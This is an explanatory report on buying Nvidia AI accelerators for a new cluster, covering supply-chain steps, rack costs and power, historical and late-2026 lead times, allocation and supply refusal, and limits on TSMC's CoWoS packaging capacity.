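# Buying frontier AI chips for a new cluster: waiting times, vendor allocation, and whether refusing supply works as a cutoff

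## What must a company buy to own an AI cluster, and from whom?

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of them, calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from chips for video games. Google designs a rival type, the TPU (tensor processing unit). A cluster is a large group of accelerators wired together to work on one job. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of accelerators or more, which developers commonly rent from cloud companies.

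A developer that rents machines needs its provider's continuing consent. If the provider denies or withdraws them, the developer suffers a cloud cutoff: its models stop running there, and it has no hardware of its own to move them to. Owning the machines removes that danger but makes the developer dependent on a chipmaker to supply them. The top generations of accelerators come from a few chipmakers, chiefly Nvidia, which relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture its chips. Dependence on a chipmaker is a weaker exposure, because a chipmaker can withhold machines it has not yet delivered but ordinarily cannot take back those already installed.

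### From design file to rack

Nvidia owns no chip factories. According to *Business*, the descriptive part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, outside suppliers handle wafer fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging, while Nvidia concentrates on design, quality assurance, marketing and customer support. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel outlined the production sequence in *Jensen Huang*, a 2026 interview with Nvidia's co-founder and then chief executive. Huang disputed much of what Patel concluded from the sequence, but not the sequence itself.

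Nvidia sends TSMC a design file. TSMC prints many copies of the design onto silicon discs called wafers, then cuts each wafer into individual chips, called dies. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and placed beside the processor so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. TSMC then joins the dies and the HBM in one package using its CoWoS process. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the finished products. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build these into servers and racks, which are cabinets of linked servers. The buyer supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and installs the racks.

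Several of these steps have more than one supplier. Nvidia also buys wafers from Samsung. It has agreed deals worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and is putting billions more into another packaging company, SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Each step still has limited capacity, and the step with the least capacity at any moment limits how many accelerators can be made.

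The supply chain runs mostly through Asia, though Nvidia says a Wistron plant in Texas already produces Blackwell hardware. In June 2026, Nvidia announced that its newest platform was ramping into full production, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries and 150 partner companies in Taiwan alone involved. So a buyer has plenty of companies to choose from at the last step, but all of them need the same Nvidia chips.

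### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia names its chip generations after scientists. Hopper is the oldest generation that still matters here, and its data-center accelerators are the H100 and the H200, which has more memory. Hopper machines have held their value better than their owners had reason to expect. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate (Observer, 2026).

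Blackwell followed in 2024, and Nvidia then upgraded it as Blackwell Ultra, whose accelerator is the B300. Buyers can get the B300 on a board, usually with eight accelerators, that a server maker fits into a fairly conventional server. They can also get it in the GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that Nvidia designed as a single machine. The G stands for Grace, Nvidia's general-purpose processor, and 72 is the number of accelerators. According to Glenn Lockwood's online notes on the hardware, each tray holds four B300s and two Grace processors, so a rack has 18 trays and 36 Graces. NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection, links all 72 accelerators.

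Vera Rubin is the newest generation. Its NVL72 rack has the same number of chips, with 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 Vera processors. Production shipments began in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and brought in nearly $20 billion. By that November, Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud. A company ordering its first cluster at the end of 2026 will therefore choose mainly between Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, with Hopper as the fallback.

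The choice matters because a building has a fixed supply of electricity. Nvidia claims that a GB300 rack delivers five times Hopper's throughput per megawatt. This is Nvidia's projection for one model, and it favors Blackwell by comparing it at a lower numerical precision with Hopper at a higher one. Even a much smaller gain would give a company with 100 megawatts a strong reason to want the newer racks.

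### Who the seller is

Huang told Patel that anyone able to operate Nvidia's systems can buy them, in any amount from one rack to $100 billion worth, and that Nvidia will help owners run them, as it did for Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Buying directly from Nvidia can take several forms. Nvidia sells complete racks, but also subsystems and modules that another company must build into a working machine, and its direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors. A large developer can agree on quantities and dates with Nvidia while a server maker builds the racks and bills the developer for them.

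**A buyer can contract with a server maker** such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo or Supermicro. This appeals to newcomers because the server maker can also supply other equipment the cluster needs. According to Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks*, Supermicro sells Vera Rubin racks together with cooling, power, networking and storage, in a standard block of 16 racks and 1,152 accelerators. However, server makers still have to get the accelerators from Nvidia, and they may be becoming more dependent on it. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* reports thin margins for server makers as Nvidia moves closer to shipping entire systems.

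A neocloud is a smaller cloud company, such as CoreWeave, Nebius or Nscale, that mainly buys accelerators and rents them out. A developer that rents from one can avoid buying and building a cluster, but it owns nothing and the neocloud can still cut off its access. Its price can also change at each renewal. According to Kress, rental rates for the B300 have risen more than 60 percent since its introduction.

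Renting from a neocloud doesn't free a developer from dependence on Nvidia either. Huang told Patel that CoreWeave and the other neoclouds would not exist without Nvidia's support. According to the Observer, Nvidia has $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds that depend on the neoclouds securing financing and getting equipment running, and in some deals it collects a share of the rental income. Because Nvidia finances its customers in this way, it could probably influence whom they serve.

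A company can also own only part of a cluster. If it buys the racks and leases the building, it depends on a landlord instead of a cloud provider. In Ohio, OpenAI plans to lease space for Nvidia hardware on a campus developed by SB Energy, and Nvidia has agreed to back that campus with guarantees of up to $105 billion.

Nvidia's accounts don't show how much of its output goes to developers that buy for themselves. Hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google) accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue for the October quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The other $47.5 billion combines neoclouds with industrial and enterprise customers.

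### The size of a 50,000-accelerator cluster

Fifty thousand accelerators is a reasonable size for a serious first cluster. The table shows the total price and power of a cluster that size for each of the two current racks, based on one estimate of price and power per rack, or a range where estimates differ.

| | GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 50,000 ÷ 72 = 694.4, so 695 | 695 |
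| Price of the racks | 695 × $3.7m to $4.0m = $2.6bn to $2.8bn | 695 × up to $8.8m = up to $6.1bn |
| Power drawn by the racks | 695 × 120 kW = 83 MW | 695 × 180 to 250 kW = 125 to 174 MW |

The racks are easy to count, but their prices are uncertain. The GB300 price is a rumor that Lockwood repeats. It is consistent with an estimate from ServeTheHome, a server hardware review site, which started from roughly $3.7 million for the previous GB200 rack and added "some" for the GB300, but both figures are informal guesses. The Rubin price is the top of the range that Tom's Hardware reported, and about $1 million of it is for storage that ships with the rack.

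The purchase price also excludes many of the costs of a working cluster. The seller's responsibility ends at its own loading dock. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, an investor's analysis that appears to cover Blackwell racks, estimates that buying a rack and putting it to work in a building that can already house it costs about $5.7 million. For 695 racks, that is roughly $4.0 billion, excluding data center construction, the main network switches that join the racks, and storage. Wing estimates that operating each rack costs another $240,000 to $410,000 a year, depending largely on the price of electricity, or $167 million to $285 million a year for the whole cluster.

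A new owner may also pay more than a hyperscaler for the same capacity. *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, an unsigned compilation of industry estimates and so a weak source, suggests $25,000 per kilowatt for the largest buyers and up to $40,000 for smaller or early ones. For 83 megawatts, that is $2.1 billion and up to $3.3 billion. Part of the difference is that the higher rate includes networking, storage and spares, which the lower one leaves out.

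The figure of 120 kilowatts per rack comes from *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, a guide from Introl, a company in the deployment business, and excludes cooling and other overhead. The compilation cites the newsletter ChinaTalk for a figure of 145 kilowatts per GB200 rack, including overhead, and the GB300 uses the same power and cooling infrastructure. At that rate the site needs 695 × 145 kW, or about 101 megawatts. Estimates for a Rubin rack range from the compilation's 180 kilowatts to Wing's figure of about 250, so a building planned around Blackwell could hold only half as many Rubin racks.

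This order of $2.6 billion to $2.8 billion is very large for the buyer, but it equals only about 2.5 percent of Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue, or about two days of sales. The true percentage is slightly lower because the server maker keeps part of the rack price. Nvidia could fill such an order quickly if it put the buyer first. It could also refuse the order with little effect on its revenue, as long as other customers were waiting for the same racks.

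### Waiting and being refused

On the August 2026 earnings call, Kress called Nvidia's forecast "a supply-constrained outlook", in the transcript published as Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Nvidia's sales were limited by how much it could get its suppliers to make. When supply is this limited, a company that orders chips has to wait in line with other customers.

Lead time, the time between placing an order and receiving the goods, has often run to many months for large orders of accelerators. The real wait is longer, because a new owner also has to raise the money, find a powered site, and install and test the machines after they arrive. Hyperscalers brought their first Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, according to Nvidia, but they had buildings and experienced staff ready.

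Supermicro took more than $60 billion in new orders in the last quarter of its fiscal 2026, compared with $39.1 billion in sales for that entire year. It expects to sell $65 billion to $72 billion in fiscal 2027, so that one quarter's orders would fill most of the year. A newcomer who orders from Supermicro after that joins the end of its backlog, the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered, unless Supermicro or Nvidia decides to move the newcomer up.

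Allocation is how a seller divides scarce supply among its customers. Huang told Patel that Nvidia fills purchase orders in the order it receives them, adjusting somewhat when a customer's data center isn't ready, and that it never sells to the highest bidder.

A supply refusal is a decision by a chipmaker or its sellers not to deliver accelerators to a particular buyer. A refusal can be hard to recognize from outside. A buyer whose delivery date keeps slipping may be unlucky, low in the allocation order, or facing an unannounced refusal, and in the current market a seller can always blame scarce supply.

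A cloud provider can stop a developer's current work because it controls the hardware the work runs on. A chipmaker that refuses supply can block the developer's next cluster but doesn't affect the existing one. The refusal also has to cover every way of getting the chips. If only Dell declines an order, the buyer can go to Supermicro or Lenovo. If Nvidia declines, the buyer can still try to buy racks from a server maker or rent them from a neocloud, so Nvidia has to get those companies to refuse too.

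## How long have buyers waited for large orders of accelerators?

Nvidia doesn't publish lead times, so the public figures come from bank analysts, server makers and unnamed people at Taiwanese manufacturers. Buyers of the H100 waited most of a year in late 2023, but only two to three months by April 2024. In November 2026, manufacturers were quoting six to nine months for the B300 and three to six months for the GB300. Even a two-month wait is long for a developer that has just lost its cloud provider.

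### The H100 shortage

In February 2024, the bank UBS told clients that the lead time for an H100 had fallen to three to four months, from eight to eleven months in late 2023, according to TechSpot. TechPowerUp reported that at the worst of the shortage, servers built around the H100 normally took 36 to 52 weeks to arrive, while the largest buyers acquired up to 150,000 accelerators each.

By April 2024, the quoted wait for H100s had fallen to 8 to 12 weeks, the shortest until then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*. TweakTown attributes the figure to Dell Taiwan's general manager, who spoke on April 9. If both quotes had held, a company that ordered in October 2023, when the quoted wait was eleven months, would have received its H100s in September 2024, and one that ordered in April 2024 would have received them by early July.

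Waits shortened partly because TSMC was rapidly expanding its CoWoS packaging capacity. According to TechSpot, the investor site Seeking Alpha thought that Nvidia was planning for capacity to grow faster than orders, or was already shipping more than customers were ordering, and probably both. Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months* raised the possibility that restrictions on sales to China had freed some capacity.

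Demand also affected waiting times. Some customers who had bought H100s in bulk were reselling them by late February, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024), as the big cloud companies made it easier to rent the same chips. TechPowerUp cites reporting by The Information that some companies had cut their orders and others had unused hardware. Long waits encourage buyers to order early and order extra, so the queue of late 2023 probably overstated how many accelerators buyers were ready to use. But Dell Taiwan's general manager still described demand as extremely high.

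### Blackwell

The move to a new chip generation can add a delay that quoted lead times don't include. *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) describes an August 2024 report in The Information that design flaws would delay Nvidia's next AI chips, called Blackwell, by at least three months. The report relied on two unidentified people who helped produce the chip and its server hardware. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, later confirmed part of the report, saying that Nvidia had changed the mask, the template TSMC uses to print the chip, so that more of the chips on each wafer would work. Fortune reported that September that he still expected to ship several billion dollars' worth of Blackwell by the end of January 2025.

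He also predicted that supply would grow every quarter and that conditions in 2025 would be "a large improvement". Nvidia's sales since then suggest that supply did grow, but demand grew faster. By mid-2026, Blackwell was late in its product cycle, when supply usually loosens. But Matt Bryson, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, found that stocks of the GB300 and B300 were still extremely tight, according to 陳 in *華爾街維持多頭共識！五星分析師：繼續看好輝達 Blackwell產品需求超預期*. A newcomer who had put off ordering in 2025, hoping for a repeat of early 2024, would have gained nothing.

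### The quotes of November 2026

The newest figures come from a late November 2026 article in Commercial Times, a Taiwanese business newspaper. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) cites them via TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. New orders take 26 to 40 weeks for the B300 and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300. Most orders placed over the previous two quarters should be complete in the second or third quarter of 2027.

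Several English and Chinese outlets repeated these numbers, but they all drew on the same article, so they don't independently confirm them. IT之家's *AI 芯片挤占消费级 GPU 产能，英伟达被曝缩减 RTX 50 系列显卡供货量* cites ODMs, the contract manufacturers that design and build servers, for the report that waits have lengthened. These companies know their own schedules well, but they also benefit when worried customers order early.

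| Date | Accelerator | Quoted lead time | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | H100 | 8 to 11 months (35 to 48 weeks) | UBS |
| February 2024 | H100 | 3 to 4 months (13 to 17 weeks) | UBS |
| April 2024 | H100 | 8 to 12 weeks | Dell Taiwan |
| November 2026 | B300 | 26 to 40 weeks | Commercial Times |
| November 2026 | GB300 | 14 to 26 weeks | Commercial Times |

The B300 wait is somewhat shorter than the H100 wait at its peak. The low end of the GB300 range, 14 weeks, is about the same as the wait that the trade press welcomed as relief in February 2024. A company that ordered on November 25, 2026 could expect its first GB300s between early March and late May 2027, and its first B300s between late May and the start of September.

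The Commercial Times figures don't include a lead time for Vera Rubin racks, and Nvidia hasn't supplied one. Known output suggests that a newcomer would wait longer for them than for the GB300. Nvidia expected about $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales in the first quarter of shipments and came close to that. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* described the projected ramp as the fastest in the company's history. At the highest reported price, an order for 50,000 Rubin accelerators would equal roughly 30 percent of that quarter's Rubin sales. A Blackwell order of the same size is a far smaller share of Nvidia's data-center revenue. To fill the Rubin order quickly, Nvidia would have to take racks from customers who had ordered earlier.

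Buyers may be able to shorten the wait by accepting older hardware. In April 2026, TrendForce (2026) expected Blackwell to make up more than 70 percent of Nvidia's high-end shipments for the year. It thought existing orders and cost-sensitive customers could keep the earlier B200 and GB200 shipping through the second half. A developer that mainly needs to stop renting machines might accept a B200 if it came sooner.

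Waiting times could also shorten again. Some neoclouds are postponing expansion because financing is tight, and they may reduce their orders, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达B300 GPU交期大幅拉长 消费显卡产能恐遭进一步挤压* (2026). A similar pullback by buyers helped end the H100 shortage.

### What a quoted lead time leaves out

These quotes apply to a company placing a new order with one of Nvidia's partners. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* reports that orders already under way are still arriving as normal, but an order can be on schedule because the schedule was long to begin with. The products that Faisal lists as arriving on time are also mostly workstations, PCs and smaller servers, so they are weak evidence about large racks. A developer that negotiates quantities and dates with Nvidia years ahead has a contract date instead, which may be better or worse than the quoted wait.

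The quoted waiting time is also usually the time until the first deliveries, while a new owner cares about when the last rack arrives. If a seller quotes 26 weeks for a 695-rack cluster and then delivers 25 racks a week, a rate chosen only for illustration, the last racks would arrive in week 53, a year after the order.

The Commercial Times estimate for whole projects supports this. A company that ordered in early June 2026, near the start of the two quarters in question, and received its last machines between April and September 2027 would have waited 43 to 69 weeks, longer than the 40 weeks at the top of the B300 quote.

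Buyers also wait between the hardware leaving the factory and its first use. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, worked through an H100 example from 2023. Foxconn mounted the chips on modules, Wistron joined eight modules on a baseboard, and Nvidia shipped the boards to server makers in July. Supermicro then had to build the servers and in many cases help install them on another continent, so it might not record the sale until October. CoreWeave could start renting the machines out only in November, four months after Nvidia's shipment and eight to nine months after production started.

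A buyer quoted a 26-week wait should ask what delivery that covers. If it covers only delivery of a board to the server maker, the cluster is still months away.

### Why would a rack arrive sooner than a board?

The quoted wait for the GB300 is 12 to 14 weeks shorter than for the B300, even though the GB300 is the more complicated product, at least in its rack form. None of the published accounts explains this, so any reason given for it is partly a guess.

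Differences in how sources label the product may account for some of it. Faisal describes the product with the 14-to-26-week wait as "rack-scale", but IT之家 and 东方财富网 write only "GB300". The same chip also goes into a desktop workstation, the DGX Station, and eTeknix assigns the 26-week figure to that version. If eTeknix is right, the wait for large racks is shorter than 26 weeks. The range is a poor guide to waits for racks if it mixes several products.

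Manufacturers have also organized much of their production around GB300 racks. TrendForce expected these racks to make up 70 to 80 percent of AI server rack shipments in 2026, according to *Nvidia Corp's GB300 platform to lead AI servers for this year* (Kao, 2026), and they had been in mass production since late 2025. This can't be the full explanation, because the ODMs have also been shifting capacity to the B300.

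The most concrete difference is in the other parts each system needs. Servers built around B300 boards usually need general-purpose processors from another company. In April 2026, lead times for those processors and for circuit boards were close to a year, according to Evertiq's *Extended lead times for key components weigh on server growth* (2026), which reports TrendForce's figures. The GB300 uses Nvidia's own Grace processor, so its buyers avoid the wait for those processors. But racks also need parts like power management chips, for which TrendForce expected lead times to reach 35 to 40 weeks, and the small controllers that let operators manage a server remotely, for which it expected 21 to 26 weeks. Component makers were giving priority to AI products, however, so the longest waits may have fallen mainly on ordinary servers.

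The processor shortage is probably the best of these explanations, but it rests on figures seven months older than the lead times it would explain. If that explanation is right, a new owner who can house liquid-cooled racks might get Blackwell Ultra hardware months before one whose building can take only conventional servers. A server maker that already had the processors in stock could also shorten the B300 wait.

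### How xAI got 100,000 accelerators running in three months

xAI is the best-known case of a new owner moving quickly. It brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s online in Memphis in about three months in 2024. Musk then announced plans to buy 50,000 H200s over the following months, which he expected to double the cluster's computing power. He wrote that he wanted to own the machines because xAI's survival depended on speed and "we must have our own hands on the steering wheel".

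xAI took three months to get the cluster running, but Fortune doesn't report how long it waited for the chips after ordering them. Musk gave xAI some Nvidia chips that were meant for Tesla, his car company, which needed them to train its self-driving software. He risked angering Tesla's shareholders. xAI was fast partly because another buyer had to wait, and a developer with no sister company ahead of it in the queue can't do the same.

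Timing also helped xAI. It was buying Hopper chips, which Nvidia had been making in volume for more than a year, and in April 2024 Dell Taiwan was quoting waits of 8 to 12 weeks for them. If xAI had started six months earlier, the normal wait would have been most of a year. According to Fortune, it is not known whether Nvidia also gave Musk preferential treatment, so it is hard to say how much a newcomer with the same money but a less famous founder could have achieved.

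xAI's experience shows that a company can install 100,000 accelerators quickly once it has the chips and somewhere to put them, but this is weak evidence about how long a newcomer would wait for the chips at the end of 2026.

### Large orders that moved slowly

A large order doesn't guarantee fast delivery. In late 2026, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies had ordered about 6 million RTX Pro 5500 chips, worth around $70 billion, but expected only tens of thousands over the next four months, according to 聯合新聞網's *下單之後癡癡等！輝達RTX晶片缺貨 陸企未來4個月到貨恐僅訂單量1%*.

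The RTX Pro 5500 is weak enough to fall below the American export threshold, so the lack of a license doesn't explain the delay. Nvidia was short of capacity and was supplying its more powerful and more profitable chips first. One major buyer estimated internally that the big Chinese cloud companies might receive about 700,000 of the chips by the end of 2027, less than 12 percent of the order. A few thousand were due before the end of 2026, but the companies could have learned almost nothing from that first delivery date about when they could finish a cluster.

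Export license requirements can stop deliveries altogether. On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring a license to ship certain advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nvidia then asked its manufacturing partners to pause deliveries of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, the Financial Times reported, and Dell and Supermicro told their customers there about the pause. According to Chen's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Deliveries to Four Southeast Asian Countries*, no one has said when shipments will resume, so the waiting time of 26 to 40 weeks no longer applies to those buyers.

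The same rules restrict overseas data centers from renting large amounts of computing power to certain customers, and sellers have started looking for new buyers for thousands of B300s. A developer with cash and a powered building, in a country that needs no license, might get some of these chips well before a new order would arrive. A few thousand would not make a 50,000-accelerator cluster, but the developer could use them while it waits for the rest.

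## Which steps of manufacture limit how many accelerators are made?

Making an accelerator from a blank silicon wafer takes roughly four to five months. The shortest wait manufacturers were quoting for a GB300 in November 2026 was 14 weeks, so a buyer who gets one that quickly must be getting chips that TSMC started making before the order. Nvidia has to start production on its own forecasts, and its output depends on TSMC's most advanced wafers, HBM, and TSMC's CoWoS packaging, all of which are scarce. Packaging is probably the tightest constraint at the end of 2026, though the evidence isn't clear-cut.

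### How long each step takes

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes behind a research institute's dataset on AI chip components, lists rough times for the main steps.

| Step | Typical time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating the processor wafers | 10 weeks | 8 to 14 weeks |
| Testing those wafers and cutting them into dies | not given | 1 to 4 weeks |
| HBM | 8 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing | 8 weeks | 6 to 10 weeks |

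Epoch AI uses these numbers mostly to estimate how long before a sale the chipmaker used each part, so they are an imperfect guide to how long each step takes.

Memory makers can produce the HBM, and other suppliers can make the substrates (the boards that carry the finished packages), while TSMC fabricates the processor wafers. Epoch AI gives no separate time for substrates but assumes that Nvidia stocks some of them in advance. Packaging can't start until both the processor dies and the HBM are ready. The shortest time from blank wafer to finished accelerator is therefore 8 + 1 + 6 = 15 weeks. The typical figures add up to 19 to 22 weeks, and the slowest to 28. An eight-week HBM batch started alongside the wafers adds no time, but a 16-week batch would delay the fastest schedule by seven weeks.

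In SemiAnalysis's H100 example from 2023, Nvidia shipped the finished boards four to five months (17 to 22 weeks) after production started, which fits the typical figures. Rack assembly follows, and there is no good public figure for that step alone.

These production times help explain the delivery times quoted in November 2026. If the slowest production run takes 28 weeks, a buyer quoted 40 weeks for a B300 will spend at least 12 of them waiting for something else, such as a place in the queue or a missing processor. A buyer quoted 14 weeks for a GB300 benefits from work already under way. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of partly finished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones, valued at cost. Not all of this stock was available to new customers. Epoch AI estimates that about $2.45 billion of the finished products were H200s that Nvidia probably meant to sell in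 China.

### What CoWoS does

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate. TSMC places the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring that carries data between them. It does this while many interposers are still joined as one wafer, then cuts the wafer apart and mounts each assembly on its substrate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the processor and the memory.

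*NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), by the chip teardown company TechInsights, describes a B200 removed from a Supermicro server. The chip has two processor dies, each nearly as large as TSMC can print in one step, with eight HBM stacks around them. Earlier Nvidia accelerators used a solid silicon interposer, while Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, a newer version of the packaging process that connects the parts through small silicon bridges.

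A packaging failure is expensive because the dies and memory already attached are scrapped with the package. According to Epoch AI, the older process succeeds 95 to 99 percent of the time. CoWoS-L started with a lower success rate, but Nvidia had fixed the problem by late 2024 by changing the Blackwell mask, and the rate rose further in 2025. Epoch AI still assumes that CoWoS-L succeeds somewhat less often than the older process.

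### Why larger packages mean fewer accelerators

Chipmakers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single step, 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. The wafer stays 300 millimeters across, so a larger interposer means fewer packages from each wafer. It also wastes more of the wafer, because large rectangles fit badly inside a circle.

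3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors* gives an interposer size of up to 2,831 square millimeters, about 3.3 reticles, for products of the B200's generation. A square interposer of that area is about 53 millimeters on each side. With a 3-millimeter margin at the wafer's edge, 16 fit on a wafer, in rows of three, five, five and three.

The size of Rubin's interposer is less certain. Live in the Future, a blog and so a weak source, puts it at 5.5 reticles and claims that a wafer may hold as few as four. That looks too low, because a square interposer of 5.5 reticles is about 69 millimeters on each side, and nine fit on a wafer in a three-by-three grid. According to TrendForce, the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus counts four interposers per wafer even at eight reticles.

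Rubin may also be smaller than that. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages can hold up to 12 HBM stacks, but a press description quoted in Parekh's *AI* gives Rubin eight, the same number as Blackwell. Sixteen for Blackwell and about nine for Rubin are reasonable estimates, though the Rubin figure could be too low.

Before losses, 50,000 Blackwell accelerators would need about 3,100 packaging wafers, and 50,000 Rubin accelerators about 5,600. Analysts estimate that TSMC will have capacity for 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. At that rate, the Blackwell order would take less than a day of output and the Rubin order a little more than a day. A single newcomer's cluster is too small to strain TSMC, but the newcomer has to wait because other customers have already claimed nearly all of the output.

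Packages will keep getting larger. TSMC plans interposers of 9.5 reticles in 2027 and 14 in 2028. One way to fit more interposers on each piece is to replace round wafers with rectangular panels. A wafer holds only four eight-reticle interposers, while Rapidus expects a panel of 510 by 515 millimeters to hold 36. TSMC is working on its own panel process, but large-scale production isn't likely before 2028, too late for a company buying its first cluster now.

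### How many wafers can TSMC package?

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. The public figures come from analysts and the Taiwanese press, who often don't say whether a figure is the average for the year or the rate at the end of it. When capacity is growing this fast, the two can differ by tens of thousands of wafers a month.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that CoWoS capacity will exceed 106,000 wafers a month in 2026. *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, cites analysts who expect 130,000 at the end of the year. Both can be right if the first figure is an average for the year. Epoch AI's sources put capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and steady growth from 70,000 to 130,000 would average 100,000 over 2026, close to the lower estimate.

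The estimates for 2027 are harder to reconcile. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, July 2026) reports "market chatter" of at least 200,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware gives a target of 227,000. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a lower estimate from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news company, that TSMC's customers will need 2.165 million wafers in 2027, about 180,000 a month on average.

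| Wafers a month | What the figure probably measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 106,000 | Average for 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| 130,000 | Rate at the end of 2026 | UDN |
| 180,000 | Average demand in 2027 | UDN, from DIGITIMES |
| 200,000 or more | Rate at some point in 2027 | Chen |
| 227,000 | Rate at the end of 2027, or an average for the whole industry | Tom's Hardware |
| 260,000 | Rate at the end of 2028 | UDN |

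If TSMC starts 2027 at 130,000 wafers a month and grows steadily, it must reach 230,000 by December to average 180,000 over the year, which is close to the 227,000 target. But 227,000 a month for a full year is 2.7 million wafers, roughly what DIGITIMES expects the whole industry to need, including packaging by ASE and Amkor. The published figure could therefore be either TSMC's monthly rate at the end of 2027 or the industry's average monthly need that year.

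The estimate of 260,000 wafers a month for the end of 2028 suggests slower growth. If capacity rises in a straight line from 130,000 at the end of 2026, it reaches 195,000 at the end of 2027. Capacity in 2027 would then average about 162,000 wafers a month, or 1.95 million for the year, which is 10 percent less than DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to want.

These forecasts change quickly. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected 88,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. In June 2026, a group of investment analysts expected 220,000 at the end of 2028, according to UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*, and the newer estimate is 40,000 higher. Recent forecasts have mostly erred low, so the 2028 figure could be too low as well.

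TSMC's own statements are vaguer but broadly agree. According to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), TSMC forecast in May that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80 percent a year, capacity would grow 19-fold over those five years, so reaching 200,000 in 2027 implies about 10,600 in 2022. That is plausible, since Epoch AI's sources put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 at the end of 2023.

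### Why TSMC can't add capacity quickly

TSMC's chief financial officer raised the company's 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items get 10 to 20 percent of that, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion. TSMC is also building 13 factories in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging.

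Paying more doesn't shorten the wait for packaging tools. Tom's Hardware reports that they used to arrive in three to six months and now take up to eight. Chen had reported at least seven to nine months in July. A tool ordered at the end of November 2026 with an eight-month wait would arrive at the end of July 2027, and TSMC would still have to install and test it. A large order from a newcomer therefore can't lead to extra packaging capacity in time to fill that order.

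TSMC's finance chief told investors that he didn't foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion plans, because TSMC prepares capacity with its tool suppliers well in advance. That can be true even when waits for tools are long, since TSMC ordered the tools for its existing plans some time ago. Problems arise when demand outgrows those plans, and by July 2026 TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. It reportedly placed this year's tool orders at existing prices instead of bargaining for its usual discounts, which suggests that it cares more about getting the tools on time than about the discount.

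Longer test times make the problem worse. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Test machines that could check 1,000 Hopper accelerators a day could check only 250 to 333 Blackwells, or as few as 143 Rubins. TSMC and its partners might need about twice as much test equipment to keep output steady while moving from Blackwell to Rubin.

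Shipping wafers overseas for packaging also adds some delay. TSMC's Arizona plants can make advanced wafers but can't yet package them, so TSMC flies them to Taiwan, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, but Wei, its chief executive, said the schedule would depend on the market. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, with output growing from the first half of 2028, but this will relieve only one part of the process.

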